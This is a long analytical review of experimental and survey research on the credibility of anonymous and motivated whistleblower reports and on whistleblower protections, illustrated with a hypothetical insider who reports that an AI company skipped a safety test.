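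The instructions may also have pulled both averages towards the same figure. They told participants that an investigation would cost approximately $50,000, and people who have just read a typical price tend to stay close to it. They also said that any unspent money would go towards a compliance programme the company badly needed. Excluding the versions that gave the facts in instalments, participants allocated about $64,500 when they had all the facts and $57,600 when they had half. The evidence for that difference is weak, but it suggests that the report's content affected the budget more than who signed it.

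Comparing these results with Hunton and Rose's can't show that a two-way channel solved the directors' problem, even if the directors' data were sound. Young's participants played hired consultants with no connection to the fraud, so they had no reputation to protect and no reason to look for an excuse. Their professional experience also varied widely, while Hunton and Rose described theirs as experienced members of corporate boards. The budgets were about equal even for reporters who sent only one message, so two-way communication can't explain why they were equal.

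Guthrie's auditors are a closer match. They also found anonymous reports less credible, but they funded investigations of anonymous and named reports about equally, without any dialogue with the reporter. Together, the two experiments suggest that professional investigators somewhat distrust anonymous reports but still investigate when the charge is serious and they can check it. An allegation of a skipped test meets both conditions, but a claim that a model is too dangerous to release does not, because the evidence would remain disputed however much investigators spent. Neither experiment shows what investigators do in that case.

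### People reading unsigned comments and news stories

Most people who read an anonymous accusation cannot investigate it or question its author. Some of their distrust seems to arise even when they know roughly who is speaking. Rains (2007), in *The impact of anonymity on perceptions of source credibility*, studied groups using electronic meeting systems, which let team members comment anonymously. The results suggested that anonymity may undermine a source's credibility and influence.

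In a meeting like that, participants presumably know that every comment comes from a colleague, so an anonymous comment resembles a whistleblower's report that comes with proof of employment. If participants still discount the comment, such proof may rule out rivals and strangers without restoring all the trust that a name would bring. Readers of a public accusation, though, might be more reassured than colleagues in a meeting to learn that the writer is an employee.

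When a news story quotes an unnamed source, the journalist may know the source's name and vouch for her. Most Americans think such sources are acceptable sometimes but not always, according to the Pew Research Center's *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories*. Many also say that unnamed sources influence their trust in a story, especially people who oppose the practice. But these are survey answers, and people may be wrong about what affects their trust.

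In one experiment with a political news story, whether the source was named, whether the journalist quoted her directly and what her political connection to the story was each had little or no effect on the story's credibility on their own. Particular combinations of the three did change it. If that holds more widely, leaving out a source's name will not reduce the credibility of every article about an AI company by the same amount.

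A more recent experiment suggests that readers may trust documents more than they trust people. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025) summarises an online test in which 1,210 US residents read the same stories with different sources. They found a story most credible when it attributed its information to public records obtained through freedom of information requests. Stories that cited academic experts were rated less credible, and stories that cited social media were rated no more credible than stories with no source.

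The tester can't count on the same advantage. A government agency releases a public record, so readers can be fairly sure it is genuine and could request a copy. Freedom of information laws generally don't cover a private company's test logs. If the tester leaks the message that cancelled the test, readers have to trust that nobody forged it. The social media result is also discouraging for anyone considering posting anonymously, although participants judged news stories that cited social media rather than the posts themselves.

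### What a description of the source adds

A journalist who can't name a source can still describe her. Calling her "a current safety researcher at the company" instead of "a source" tells readers that she works there, which rules out a rival if the journalist has checked, and that she could plausibly know about a skipped test through her job. It doesn't tell them whether she saw the event herself or has a grudge.

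How much a published story should raise a reader's confidence depends on how well the journalist checked the source. In the earlier example, the reader was 42 per cent confident that the company had skipped its test when a rival might have written the post, and 71 per cent confident once the writer was proven to be an insider. If the journalist catches four out of five impostors, the probability that the rival's charge is published falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and a reader of the published story should be about 61 per cent confident.

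So describing an anonymous source adds the most credibility when readers trust the newspaper and mainly worry that the source is an impostor. The word "current" does almost nothing to reassure a reader who thinks reporters print whatever they hear. Journalists can make the description more useful by telling readers how they know it is true. Trusting News' *If you’re changing practices around naming sources, tell your audience* advises newsrooms to explain why they grant anonymity and how they guard against errors. Readers surveyed by Poynter (2005), a journalism institute, similarly wanted newspapers to point out anonymity clearly and give the reason for it, unless the reason would identify the source. A great majority were content with guidelines that required, among other things, that the source be reliable and in a position to know, provided that newspapers followed them.

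This advice is sensible, but neither the guidance nor the survey measures how much an explanation changes belief. A useful experiment would give readers the same warning about an AI model, attributed to "a source", "an employee" or "a current safety researcher whose job we confirmed". Its designers would also need to ask how many employees fit each description.

### Real stakes, documents and conversations

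Short invented cases like these, called vignettes, isolate the effect of naming the reporter very well. But an invented accusation is neither true nor false, so they can't show whether participants judged it correctly. When Young's participants marked down anonymous reports by 6.5 points, they might have been unfair to honest reporters, or not sceptical enough. Substantiation rates from company hotlines matter because we can't tell which without knowing how often real anonymous reports turn out to be true.

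Participants also risk very little. Young offered a $3 charitable donation for taking part, and no participant had to justify spending $60,000 on a false alarm to a board. A real investigator may report to the person she is investigating, or have approved the accounts herself. At an AI company, she might own shares that will lose value if she delays a release. Such pressures could make anonymity a much more convenient excuse for dismissing a report than it was in the experiments. But she might also take a report more seriously than participants did, because ignoring a warning that later proves correct could end her career.

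Young's participants received financial statements and an organisation chart to help them judge the accusation, but they couldn't request the invoices or phone the freight company. A real investigator would do both early on, and the answers might soon make the reporter's name irrelevant. An investigator could similarly check the logs for the cancelled cyberattack test, but if the company has deleted them, the tester's credibility matters far more than the reporter's did in any of these experiments.

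Participants also read somebody else's conversation, so they couldn't ask a question that only a member of the testing team could answer, or return a week later to see whether the story had changed. Young suggests having live participants play both the reporter and the investigator, and making investigators divide a limited budget between several reports. Such experiments could show whether investigators spend less on anonymous reports when money is limited. To reproduce the tester's situation, the experiments would have to last for weeks, because an investigator who keeps getting accurate answers has more reason to trust her, and every answer gives the company another chance to identify her.

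## Experiments on accusers who stand to gain

Young's and Guthrie's participants couldn't tell why an anonymous employee had accused his company. In other experiments, people know who the accuser is and can see what he would gain if they believed him. The experiments most like a dispute between competing companies are about politicians accused of taking bribes. In some versions, the accusation comes from the party that hopes to replace them.

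### Speaking for and against one's own interest

Research on persuasion typically finds that people discount a message that suits the speaker and give extra credit to one that doesn't. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment that Wood ran with Eagly and Chaiken. Participants read about a small town whose main industry had to change how it disposed of its waste. Major changes would put the company's finances at risk, while gradual ones might permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech taking the environmental side.

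The experimenters varied whether the lawyer had connections with environmental or industrial interests, and whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who relied on tourism. When the speech matched his background, participants thought that he was sincere but that his past had distorted his view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When he told the audience what it wanted to hear, they doubted that he meant it, which she calls a reporting bias. In both cases he persuaded them less than when he said something that his background or audience gave him no reason to say.

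Either bias could affect what people at a rival AI company say about the skipped cyberattack test. An engineer there may sincerely believe that the other company is reckless because everyone she works with does, while a lobbyist may make the same charge without believing it. Proving that the engineer is honest wouldn't help her much, since readers doubt her information more than her honesty, so she would have to show how she knows.

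The tester at the accused company is in a better position, especially if she owns shares that her accusation could devalue. But readers can credit her for that only if they know what she stands to lose, which they don't learn from an anonymous post. A journalist who had checked could describe her as "an employee who owns shares in the company". That would restore some of the credit, and it wouldn't help the company identify her if most of the staff own shares.

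Researchers haven't always found the effect. Wood mentions a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, in which a speaker who said what listeners expected of him lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker they had no expectations about. If that is typical, an obvious sacrifice may help a speaker more than an obvious interest hurts him. Wood also predicted that speaking against one's interest would stop helping when the claim was very far from what listeners already believed, because they would look for a reason other than its truth to explain why the speaker made it. Someone who finds warnings about AI absurd may decide that a tester who risks her shares to issue one is deluded.

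### A mayor accused by his opponents

*Can Citizens Discern?* (Weitz-Shapiro and Winters, 2015) tested whether voters discount an accusation from a political opponent. In May 2013, interviewers told 2,002 people across Brazil about a fictional mayor, Carlos, who was running for re-election after four years of economic growth and improving public services. In some versions, Carlos or his officials had taken bribes for city contracts, according to a federal audit. In others, the opposition party made the accusation, and in one the bribes were "well known in the city". The rest heard nothing about bribes, or heard that Carlos was known not to take them. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 1 (not at all likely) to 4 (very likely).

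| Source of the accusation | Average willingness to vote for Carlos |
| --- | --- |
| No accusation | 3.38 |
| Opposition party | 2.37 |
| No source given | 2.18 |
| Federal audit | 2.07 |

The opposition party had an obvious motive, but its accusation reduced support by about 1.0 points, more than three-quarters of the 1.3-point drop caused by the audit's. Weitz-Shapiro and Winters believe the interviewers didn't use the versions in a completely random order, but the groups looked alike, and adjusting for respondents' characteristics didn't change the results.

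The gap of 0.3 points is too large to attribute to chance, but it probably overstates the effect of motive. Federal auditors have examined the city's accounts and an opposition party may not have, so respondents had two reasons to prefer the audit. A cleaner experiment would compare the opposition party with a neutral group that had seen the same documents.

Carlos lost more support when the accusation had no source than when it came from the opposition, so a rival might do more damage by making an accusation anonymously. This may not apply to an unsigned post about an AI company, because the version without a source presented the bribery as common knowledge, while the post is only one stranger's claim.

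The best-educated respondents distinguished most sharply between the two named sources. The gap was 0.47 points among people with at least some higher education, and there was none among those who hadn't completed primary school (a group of only 117 people). This difference came mostly from doubt about the opposition, since people reacted to the audit in much the same way whatever their schooling. The gap didn't rise steadily with political knowledge. It was 0.51 points among respondents who answered two questions about politics correctly and 0.26 among those who got both wrong, but it was smallest among those who got one right.

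### Weaker results in Argentina, and a different question in Colombia

Winters and Weitz-Shapiro (2018), in *Information credibility and responses to corruption*, repeated the experiment in Argentina, replacing the federal audit with an independent non-profit organisation. They describe it as a successful replication, as does FORRT's *Can Citizens Discern?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. That description is generous given the detailed results in the 2018 paper's appendix.

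Overall, 82 per cent of respondents would support a mayor whom nobody had accused, 46 per cent one accused by the opposition, and 38 per cent one accused by the non-profit. The opposition's charge again did about four-fifths as much damage as the neutral one, but the difference narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). In the versions that didn't mention the mayor's party, which most resembled the Brazilian experiment, support was nearly equal, at 39 and 37 per cent. Winters and Weitz-Shapiro found that people also remembered these versions less well, and speculate that Argentines pay closer attention when a story includes party labels.

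The Argentine results also make it less clear who is best at spotting a motive. People with some higher education distinguished between the sources by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for people without it. But the gap was only 3 points among people who knew a lot about politics, and 10 among those who knew little. Supporters of the mayor's party were more forgiving of him overall, but they didn't discount the other party's accusation noticeably more than anyone else did. Only about 30 of these supporters heard each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

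*Says Who?* (Botero, Castro Cornejo and colleagues, 2015) compared accusers with no obvious stake in the outcome. Respondents in Colombia read that the leading national newspaper, a court or an election-monitoring non-profit had accused a fictional candidate for congress of corruption. The newspaper's accusation reduced trust in the candidate and willingness to vote for him more than the other two did. Among respondents who trusted courts or non-profits more than newspapers, its effect was no larger than the others'.

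Weitz-Shapiro and Winters point out that all three Colombian sources had reasons to be accurate. The experiment therefore measures which sources people already trust rather than whether they notice a motive to lie. This may explain why education had the opposite effect from the one in Brazil. Less educated Colombians distinguished more between the newspaper and the other sources, and Botero and colleagues suspect that many of them didn't know the non-profits and had mixed feelings about the courts. People may likewise doubt a tester who takes her story to a little-known AI safety group, even if the group has nothing to gain.

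### Whether people discount by the right amount

As with Young's invented company, the experiments can't show whether respondents were too trusting, because that depends on how much more likely an opposition party is to accuse a corrupt mayor than an honest one. Suppose a voter starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the mayor takes bribes, and that an audit is twenty times as likely to report bribery if he does. An audit's finding should raise her belief to 83 per cent. If support for Carlos fell in proportion to belief, the Brazilian respondents reacted as though the opposition's accusation had raised their belief to about 69 per cent. That would be right if opposition parties were about nine times as likely to accuse a corrupt mayor as an honest one. If they were only twice as likely, the right figure would be 33 per cent, and the respondents would have been much too trusting.

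Support may not follow belief so closely, though. A voter who refuses to back anyone with a serious chance of being corrupt would punish a mayor equally whether that chance was 69 or 83 per cent. Torres-Raposo and Duch (2025), in *Government Audits of Municipal Corruption and Belief Updating*, measured beliefs directly in an experiment that randomly assigned more than 5,000 Chileans to see WhatsApp videos about real audit findings. The videos changed what people believed about corruption in their local government, to a similar degree across parties, but the size of the change hardly depended on how much wrongdoing the auditors had found. Readers may likewise react to an accusation against an AI company without paying much attention to how serious it is.

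Weitz-Shapiro and Winters note that an opposition party that accused every mayor would soon lose its credibility, so it has a reason to be selective. An AI company that criticises a competitor under its own name has the same reason to be selective. If it posts anonymously, it doesn't risk its reputation, so readers should discount an anonymous accusation that may come from a rival more heavily than one a rival has signed.

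Court records give some idea of how accusers who stand to gain behave in practice. Feierherd, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Tuñón (2023), in *Witch Hunts?*, collected the corruption complaints filed in federal courts in Buenos Aires between 2013 and 2021, a period with eleven national elections. They found 24 per cent more days with a complaint against a politician in the week before an election than in the week after. Corruption is unlikely to change that much in two weeks, so accusers seem to choose when to file. Politicians also enlist little-known associates, lawyers and non-profits to file complaints for them, so the name on a complaint may not show who wanted it filed.

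This timing doesn't show that the complaints are false, because a politician with genuine evidence would also save it for when voters are listening. Some do turn out to be false, though. Feierherd and colleagues mention a candidate in Buenos Aires in 2005 whose rivals accused him of leaving more than $2 million out of his financial records. The allegation badly hurt his campaign and later proved baseless. A regulator who hears about a skipped safety test just before a competitor's launch has good reason to ask why the tip came that week, but should still ask for the test logs.

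### Grudges, rewards and sacrifices

When people are asked why an insider reported wrongdoing, they mostly mention concern for others, a sense of duty, a wish to harm the company or hope of personal gain. Their guesses depend partly on whether she went to her employer, the authorities or the press. In scenario experiments, people's opinions of her moral character were related to how far they thought she acted from concern, duty or a wish to do harm, while suspected self-interest seemed to matter less. But the experimenters varied where she reported and left participants to infer her motives, so someone who already disliked her may have assumed she had a grudge.

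In experiments on cooperation at work, employees cooperate less with a known whistleblower than with a colleague who reported nothing, and less still if the whistleblower received a reward. Keeping her name secret would protect her from this. But the drop in cooperation is weak evidence about her credibility, since colleagues may avoid her because they believe she told the truth and got someone into trouble.

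A grudge makes a false report more likely, but it can also make a true one more likely if an employee who used to keep quiet out of loyalty no longer feels loyal. Giving up pay to speak is good evidence that an employee believes what she says, but much weaker evidence that she is right, because a sincere tester may have misunderstood why her manager cancelled a test.

### When a company attacks its critic's motives

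In both the pollution and the corruption experiments, the researchers told participants what the accuser stood to gain, either before or along with the accusation. The accused never responded by attacking the accuser's motives, and the accuser never volunteered them. The results therefore don't show how much such an attack would hurt a critic, or whether she could soften it by disclosing her funding first. Participants in the pollution experiment discounted the lawyer's speech even though they knew his background from the start, so advance knowledge alone doesn't seem to prevent this. They might have thought better of him if he had raised the subject himself.

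The effect of an attack may also fade. Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook page about a 1951 experiment by Hovland and Weiss, reports that expert authors at first persuaded more people than less credible authors did, but that four weeks later both had persuaded equally many. If readers of AI news also remember a charge and forget who made it, a company that discredits an honest critic may benefit for only a few weeks. For the same reason, a rival's false charge could become more convincing with time.

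None of these experiments involved critics of AI companies. Applying the corruption results to such critics assumes that readers can recognise a competitor's interest as easily as voters recognise an opposition party's, which seems doubtful when the critic's connection to the competitor is a grant or a former job. It also assumes that people judge accusations about AI as they judge accusations of corruption, although almost everyone disapproves of bribery and people disagree about how dangerous AI models are. Weitz-Shapiro and Winters cite research in which well-informed people were especially resistant to new information on divisive issues, so the readers who know most about AI may not be the best judges of who is telling the truth about it.

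### Paid by a rival, useful to a rival, or false

A company that calls its critics tools of a competitor may mean that the competitor pays them, that their accusation helps the competitor, or that the accusation is false. People often treat these claims as one, but each requires different evidence and should affect a reader's beliefs differently.

A charge that damages one AI developer helps its rivals whether it is true or false, so the benefit alone is not evidence for or against the charge. When Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, accused the company of poor security in 2022, he helped Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying it, but that had no bearing on whether the accusation was true. The benefit matters when the rival could have written the charge itself, as with the unsigned post that left readers 42 per cent confident instead of 71. Once investigators have confirmed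 that the tester wrote it and has no connection to the rival, they can ignore the benefit to the rival.

Payment can make a critic less reliable, but it can also make her better at finding real faults. Suppose a research group takes no money from AI companies and, like the insider in the earlier example, has a 0.30 probability of reporting a real violation and a 0.03 probability of making a false report. A reader should be 71 per cent confident in its report. A competitor then funds the group, which raises its probability of catching a real violation to 0.60. If pressure to please the competitor also raises the probability of a false report to 0.15, the reader should be only 50 per cent confident. But if the group resists the pressure and that probability stays at 0.03, the reader should be 83 per cent confident, more than before the group took the money.

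A competitor's funding of a critic is therefore most worrying if it depended on finding something damaging, or if the competitor could stop the critic from publishing a favourable result. Bank records, or the kind of information OpenAI sought when it subpoenaed non-profit critics, might show that the competitor paid the critic without showing whether either condition applied.

Even honest research can mislead if a competitor chooses its target. Suppose one developer pays a research group to investigate another, and the group correctly reports that the second developer skipped a test. Readers should believe the report, but they shouldn't conclude that the first developer is more careful, because nobody paid the group to investigate that developer.

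To show that the charge is false, the company needs evidence about the test. It could let a regulator inspect the logs, or have the people who ran the test describe what they did. If it could easily provide such evidence but talks only about the critic's funding, readers have some reason to be more suspicious, although it may have security reasons for keeping the logs from the public. If the logs show that nobody ran the test, the regulator can act on them even if a competitor paid for the report that prompted the inspection.

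## Experiments on protection and willingness to report

A regulator will rarely inspect the logs that would reveal a skipped test unless somebody reports a problem. Economists have run experiments to learn whether protecting insiders makes them more willing to report misconduct, and whether it also makes them more willing to lie. Laboratory experiments suit these questions because the experimenter knows who broke the rules and can count both false reports and unreported misconduct.

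### A manager, an employee and a prosecutor

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a game played by about 650 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, the players formed new groups of four: a manager, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The manager could break a rule to gain 50 points at the bystander's expense. The employee could then ask the prosecutor to investigate, whether or not the manager had broken the rule. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had asked. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty manager paid a 60-point fine. Finally, the manager could dismiss the employee, who would then lose a 40-point wage.

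Half of the employees produced 80 points for the manager and half produced 30, while a replacement would produce 70. A manager therefore gained 40 points by dismissing a less productive employee but lost 10 by dismissing a productive one. If he dismissed a productive employee who had reported him, he gave up 10 points to retaliate.

Mechtenberg and colleagues compared four rules for when reporting protected an employee from dismissal. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the less productive employees. A false report is one that an employee would make about an innocent manager.

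| When a report protected the employee | Misconduct that employees would report | False reports | Share of reports that were true | Share of reports that prosecutors investigated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 76%, 64% | 23%, 14% | 71% | 93% |
| Always | 97%, 89% | 81%, 38% | 58% | 65% |
| If the prosecutor investigated | 90%, 81% | 72%, 27% | 54% | 79% |
| If the investigation found misconduct | 92%, 80% | 19%, 5% | 76% | 79% |

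Without protection, managers dismissed 30 per cent of the productive employees who reported and only 1 per cent of those who kept quiet. Managers dismissed almost all the less productive employees, whether or not they reported.

Automatic protection made employees more willing to report misconduct, but it didn't make managers behave better. Managers with less productive employees broke the rule 38 per cent of the time without protection and 39 per cent with it. Among managers with productive employees, the rate rose from 42 to 56 per cent, although that increase could be due to chance. The share of misconduct that went undetected also rose, from 29 to 38 per cent, because prosecutors ignored more of the reports.

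The manager always learned whether the employee had reported him, both in the version with no protection and in the version with automatic protection. Comparing the two therefore tests immunity rather than anonymity. Immunity stops a manager from punishing an employee even if he knows that she reported him.

### Why protection can make a true report less convincing

A less productive employee in this game was almost certain to lose her job. With automatic protection she could save it by reporting her manager, even if he had done nothing wrong. On average across the two types of employee, protection raised the reporting of real misconduct from 70 to 93 per cent, but it raised false reporting from about 18 to about 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a report therefore fell from 3.8 to 1.6. A regulator who initially saw a 20 per cent chance that a company had skipped its test should be 49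 per cent confident after a report made without protection, but only 28 per cent confident after one made with it.

Compared with ignoring a report, investigating left a prosecutor 10 points better off if the manager was guilty and 20 points worse off if he was innocent. A prosecutor therefore gained on average only if the chance of guilt was above two-thirds. Without protection, 71 per cent of reports were true, just above that threshold. With automatic protection, only 58 per cent were true, so a selfish prosecutor would have ignored every report. Many prosecutors investigated anyway, apparently because they cared about the bystander. An earlier draft by Mechtenberg and colleagues, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), reports that prosecutors who split a sum of money equally in a separate game were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept it all.

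False reports don't explain all of the prosecutors' doubt, though. When employees earned protection only if the investigation found misconduct, 76 per cent of reports were true, a higher share than with no protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79 per cent of reports, compared with 93 per cent without protection. The 2020 version of the paper compares this strict rule with one that protected an employee whenever the prosecutor investigated, so the rules differ only in whether she has to be right. That requirement removed most of the false reports but left the investigation rate at 79 per cent. The 2017 draft attributed more of the doubt to false claims, because prosecutors investigated more often under the strict rule than under automatic protection, but those two rules also differed in what the manager learned about the report. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors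 may underestimate how informative reports are once whistleblowers have protection.

If officials behave like these students, they may take the tester less seriously because the law protects her, even if few protected employees lie.

The strict rule looks like the best of the four only because investigations in the game were instant and never wrong. A real tester would have to risk her job until somebody proved her right. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer. Several German courts upheld her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights took her side. In the 2017 draft, they tried a version of the strict rule in which an investigation missed 30 per cent of real misconduct. Employees reported misconduct about as often as before, but managers seemed to commit it more often, 32 per cent of the time instead of 20 with less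 productive employees and 65 per cent instead of 46 with productive ones.

Making investigations cheaper would probably be better. The two-thirds threshold comes from the costs that the experimenters chose. A regulator that can demand test logs at little expense and expects a dangerous release to do great harm should act on a much weaker suspicion, so a moderate number of false reports wouldn't stop it from investigating the true ones.

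The game also probably exaggerates how often protected employees lie, as Mechtenberg and colleagues acknowledge, because a false report could not harm an employee's reputation or future job prospects. In another pair of versions, they made the replacement no more productive than the weaker employee, so managers had less reason to dismiss anybody. With protection, employees in these versions reported more than 90 per cent of misconduct, up from about half. Managers with less productive employees also broke the rule less often, 32 per cent of the time instead of 50. But prosecutors became just as doubtful as in the earlier versions, investigating 65 per cent of reports instead of 94.

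Official statistics don't show how common false claims are. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration dismissed 56 per cent of the nearly 28,000 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. But these were requests for protection against retaliation, and an agency can reject such a request even if the person's original report was true.

### Anonymity, immunity and trust

Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, tested anonymity and immunity separately and together, with 147 students at the same university. A manager could embezzle 50 points, which made a third person lose 90. An employee could report him, truthfully or falsely. Every report led to an investigation, so the employee had no prosecutor to persuade. An investigated manager lost 10 points, and another 60 if he had embezzled.

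The manager then chose how to treat the employee. He could send her up to 60 points, which tripled when she received them, and hope that she would return more than he had sent. Or he could take up to 30 points from her. Under immunity, he couldn't take any points from an employee who had reported him. Under anonymity, he found out about the report only after making this choice.

| Protection | Managers who embezzled | Embezzlement that employees would report | False reports | Managers who entrusted points |
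| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 72% | 13% | 30% |
| Anonymity | 32% | 84% | 22% | 34% |
| Immunity | 24% | 87% | 31% | 26% |
| Both | 8% | 89% | 54% | 17% |

Immunity on its own increased true and false reports and reduced embezzlement, all by more than chance would explain. Anonymity on its own changed all three in the same direction, but by amounts that could be due to chance. That doesn't show that anonymity is weaker, because the experiment measured its effect less precisely. Wallmeier added immunity halfway through each session, so he could compare the same people with and without it. To test anonymity he had to compare different people, and the anonymous sessions had only 19 managers. The rounds with immunity always came second, though, so managers may have embezzled less in them partly because they had learned what happens to embezzlers. Managers whose employee had reported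 them in one round were less likely to embezzle in the next.

With both protections, managers almost stopped embezzling, but employees made more false reports than in any other condition. Employees reported their manager in 58 per cent of rounds, but he had embezzled in only 8 per cent, so about one report in seven was true. With no protection, about four in five were true. An official who judged the two systems by their substantiation rates would conclude that protection had failed badly, even though embezzlement was four-fifths lower. When wrongdoing is rarer, a report is less likely to be true, even if the people reporting are just as honest.

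Cooperation also fell when Wallmeier added immunity to anonymity. The share of managers who entrusted the employee with any points dropped from 34 to 17 per cent. He attributes this to managers treating silence as a sign of loyalty. Managers who had embezzled without being reported were more willing to trust an employee afterwards. With both protections, employees reported every case of embezzlement, so managers never saw this sign.

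The managers were wrong to rely on silence about embezzlement, because employees who had kept quiet weren't noticeably more likely to return a profit. The drop in cooperation is a real loss, but part of what disappeared was a reward for covering up. A company that promotes testers who never complain might make the same mistake and think it is rewarding reliability.

Anonymity was also unusually secure in this game. The manager got a new employee every round, so he could not retaliate after learning about the report. The tester's manager, by contrast, has months to work out which of the twelve she is.

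### Garbled surveys at a garment manufacturer

A student who lost her job in the first game gave up 40 points, worth less than three euros. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) studied people with real jobs to lose. They worked with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and surveyed 2,245 workers at two plants by phone about harassment. The company employed more than 25,000 people, according to *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Heath, one of the researchers, says that about 80 per cent of the workers and fewer than 10 per cent of the managers were women.

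Some workers, chosen at random, answered ordinary direct questions. For the others, software recorded a random subset of answers as complaints. The researchers call this "hard" garbling, to distinguish it from an older method in which the respondent uses something like a die to decide whether to answer truthfully. The older method asks an innocent respondent to say "yes" to something that never happened, and she may refuse. With hard garbling, she can tell the truth because the software does the garbling. The researchers, writing on the development economics site VoxDev, trace the idea to Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theory, in which random investigations protect an informant.

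Compared with direct questioning, garbling raised the reported rate of physical harassment from 1.5 to roughly 5.9 per cent (an increase of 290 per cent), of sexual harassment from 1.8 to roughly 6.7 per cent (271 per cent) and of threatening behaviour from 9.9 to roughly 14.4 per cent (45 per cent). The rates under garbling are corrected for the false complaints that the software added.

The percentage increases differ widely, but each amounts to between four and five workers in every hundred. Perhaps much the same workers had been hiding all three kinds of harassment. Or a few workers may have answered carelessly once they knew that the software might record a complaint anyway, which would also add a similar amount to each rate. The increases alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

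The researchers also tried two other ways to make workers more candid. Interviewers spent time building rapport with some of them, which had no clear effect overall, though Boudreau and colleagues say it may have affected men and women differently. For other workers, the survey didn't ask which team they were on. This didn't significantly increase reporting, and it meant the researchers couldn't calculate anything about particular teams. If that result holds elsewhere, companies may gain little by leaving out the question, though workers on a small team, such as a group of twelve testers, would have more reason to worry about answering it.

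In a newer abstract for the same paper, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues conclude that harassment was widespread, that most managers took part, and that victims were isolated. Garbled data can show that most managers are involved even though they can't prove that any one worker complained. Suppose that software turns a fifth of "no" answers into complaints at random, and that a company has 1,000 teams of ten. If nobody had really complained, about 107 teams would have no recorded complaints. If only 43 do, then about 60 per cent of teams must contain at least one real complaint, although the company can't tell which complaints are real.

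If most victims are the only ones in their team, an escrow system that requires a matching accusation from the same team would leave most of their accusations sealed. This is less of a problem for the tester, because several of her colleagues probably know about the cancelled test.

A large AI company or its regulator could use a garbled survey to learn how often staff feel pressure to skip safety tests, but the testing team alone would be too small for such a survey.

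### Paying people to report

Economists worry that a reward might discourage people who would otherwise report out of conscience or to earn other people's approval, because they don't want to look as though they did it for the money. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). According to Wallmeier, rewards made people in the experiment more willing to report and didn't substantially weaken their other motives. Schmolke and Utikal also found that rewards increased reporting, as did fines for staying silent and direct orders to report.

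A field experiment by Fiorin had the opposite result. Employees in an education system became less willing to report absent colleagues when they were paid for it and the reports had consequences for those colleagues. The results may differ because taking money to get a co-worker into trouble feels worse than taking it to expose a fraud. A tester who blames the company for the cancelled test might welcome a reward for reporting it but refuse one for accusing a friend.

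Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that the experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo left out false reports, retaliation by the employer and the prosecutor's reaction. The experiment therefore can't show whether rewards would make officials more sceptical. In *Whistleblowing*, a survey of the economic literature, Bigus and Momsen (2023) find that rewards strengthen the incentive to report in theory but may have unwanted side effects.

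The risk of false reports should depend on when whistleblowers are paid. Automatic job protection in the Hamburg game was in effect a reward of 40 points for any report, true or false. The US securities regulator, by contrast, doesn't pay rewards for claims that turn out to be fraudulent. This policy resembles the strict rule in the game, under which an employee gained nothing by lying. It also has the same disadvantage for the tester, who might need the money long before the case ends.

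### Comparing the four, and what other studies have confirmed

Anonymity and garbling work by leaving the manager unsure whom to punish, so they require many possible reporters. Immunity and rewards can work in small groups too. A rule against dismissing the tester protects her as well in a team of twelve as in a company of thousands, provided that somebody enforces it, and a large enough payment compensates her even if everyone knows what she did. But she generally has to identify herself at some point to claim either one. Immunity is most valuable to employees who expect to lose their jobs anyway, so it attracts some who have nothing true to report. Anonymity doesn't protect their jobs in this way, though it makes it safer to act on a grudge.

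Immunity increased both true and false reports in both Hamburg games. This is the best-supported result, although the two studies aren't fully independent because they used the same laboratory and research grant. Their results differ on whether immunity reduces misconduct, possibly because only one game had human prosecutors. In Wallmeier's game, every report automatically led to an investigation, and managers embezzled less. In the game that Mechtenberg and colleagues describe in 2020, prosecutors became more sceptical as reports increased, and the benefit mostly disappeared. That scepticism appeared in all four versions with protection, but Wallmeier's game couldn't test for it.

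The evidence on garbling comes from one company. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a further trial, registered on 31 December 2025. It lists an investigator at Ben-Gurion University, where González-Torres works, so a successful result may not be independent confirmation.

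## What company hotline records show

Employees often report through a telephone line or web form that their employer buys from an outside firm, and some of these firms publish statistics on the reports they receive. The largest collection is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Safecall's *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) draws on a British service with 1,200 clients. Both companies sell hotlines, so they have an interest in showing that hotlines are busy and useful, and their records leave out employers that never bought one.

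### The main figures

NAVEX calculates each figure separately for every organisation and reports the median. At the median organisation, 55 per cent of reports in 2025 were anonymous, down from about 65 per cent in 2009. The share has stayed between 54 and 56 per cent since 2022.

About 28 per cent of all 2.37 million reports were anonymous, calculated by weighting the anonymous share NAVEX gives for each of 24 subjects by how common the subject is. This is probably lower than 55 per cent because some large employers also log many complaints that people make in person, almost always under their own names.

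The median substantiation rate was 50 per cent for named reports and 34 per cent for anonymous ones, and neither rate has changed much in three years. Anonymous cases took only a few days longer to close. The median closing time for all cases rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. NAVEX doesn't know why, but suggests that cases have become more complex, that companies have cut staff, and that investigators now have to check the output of AI tools.

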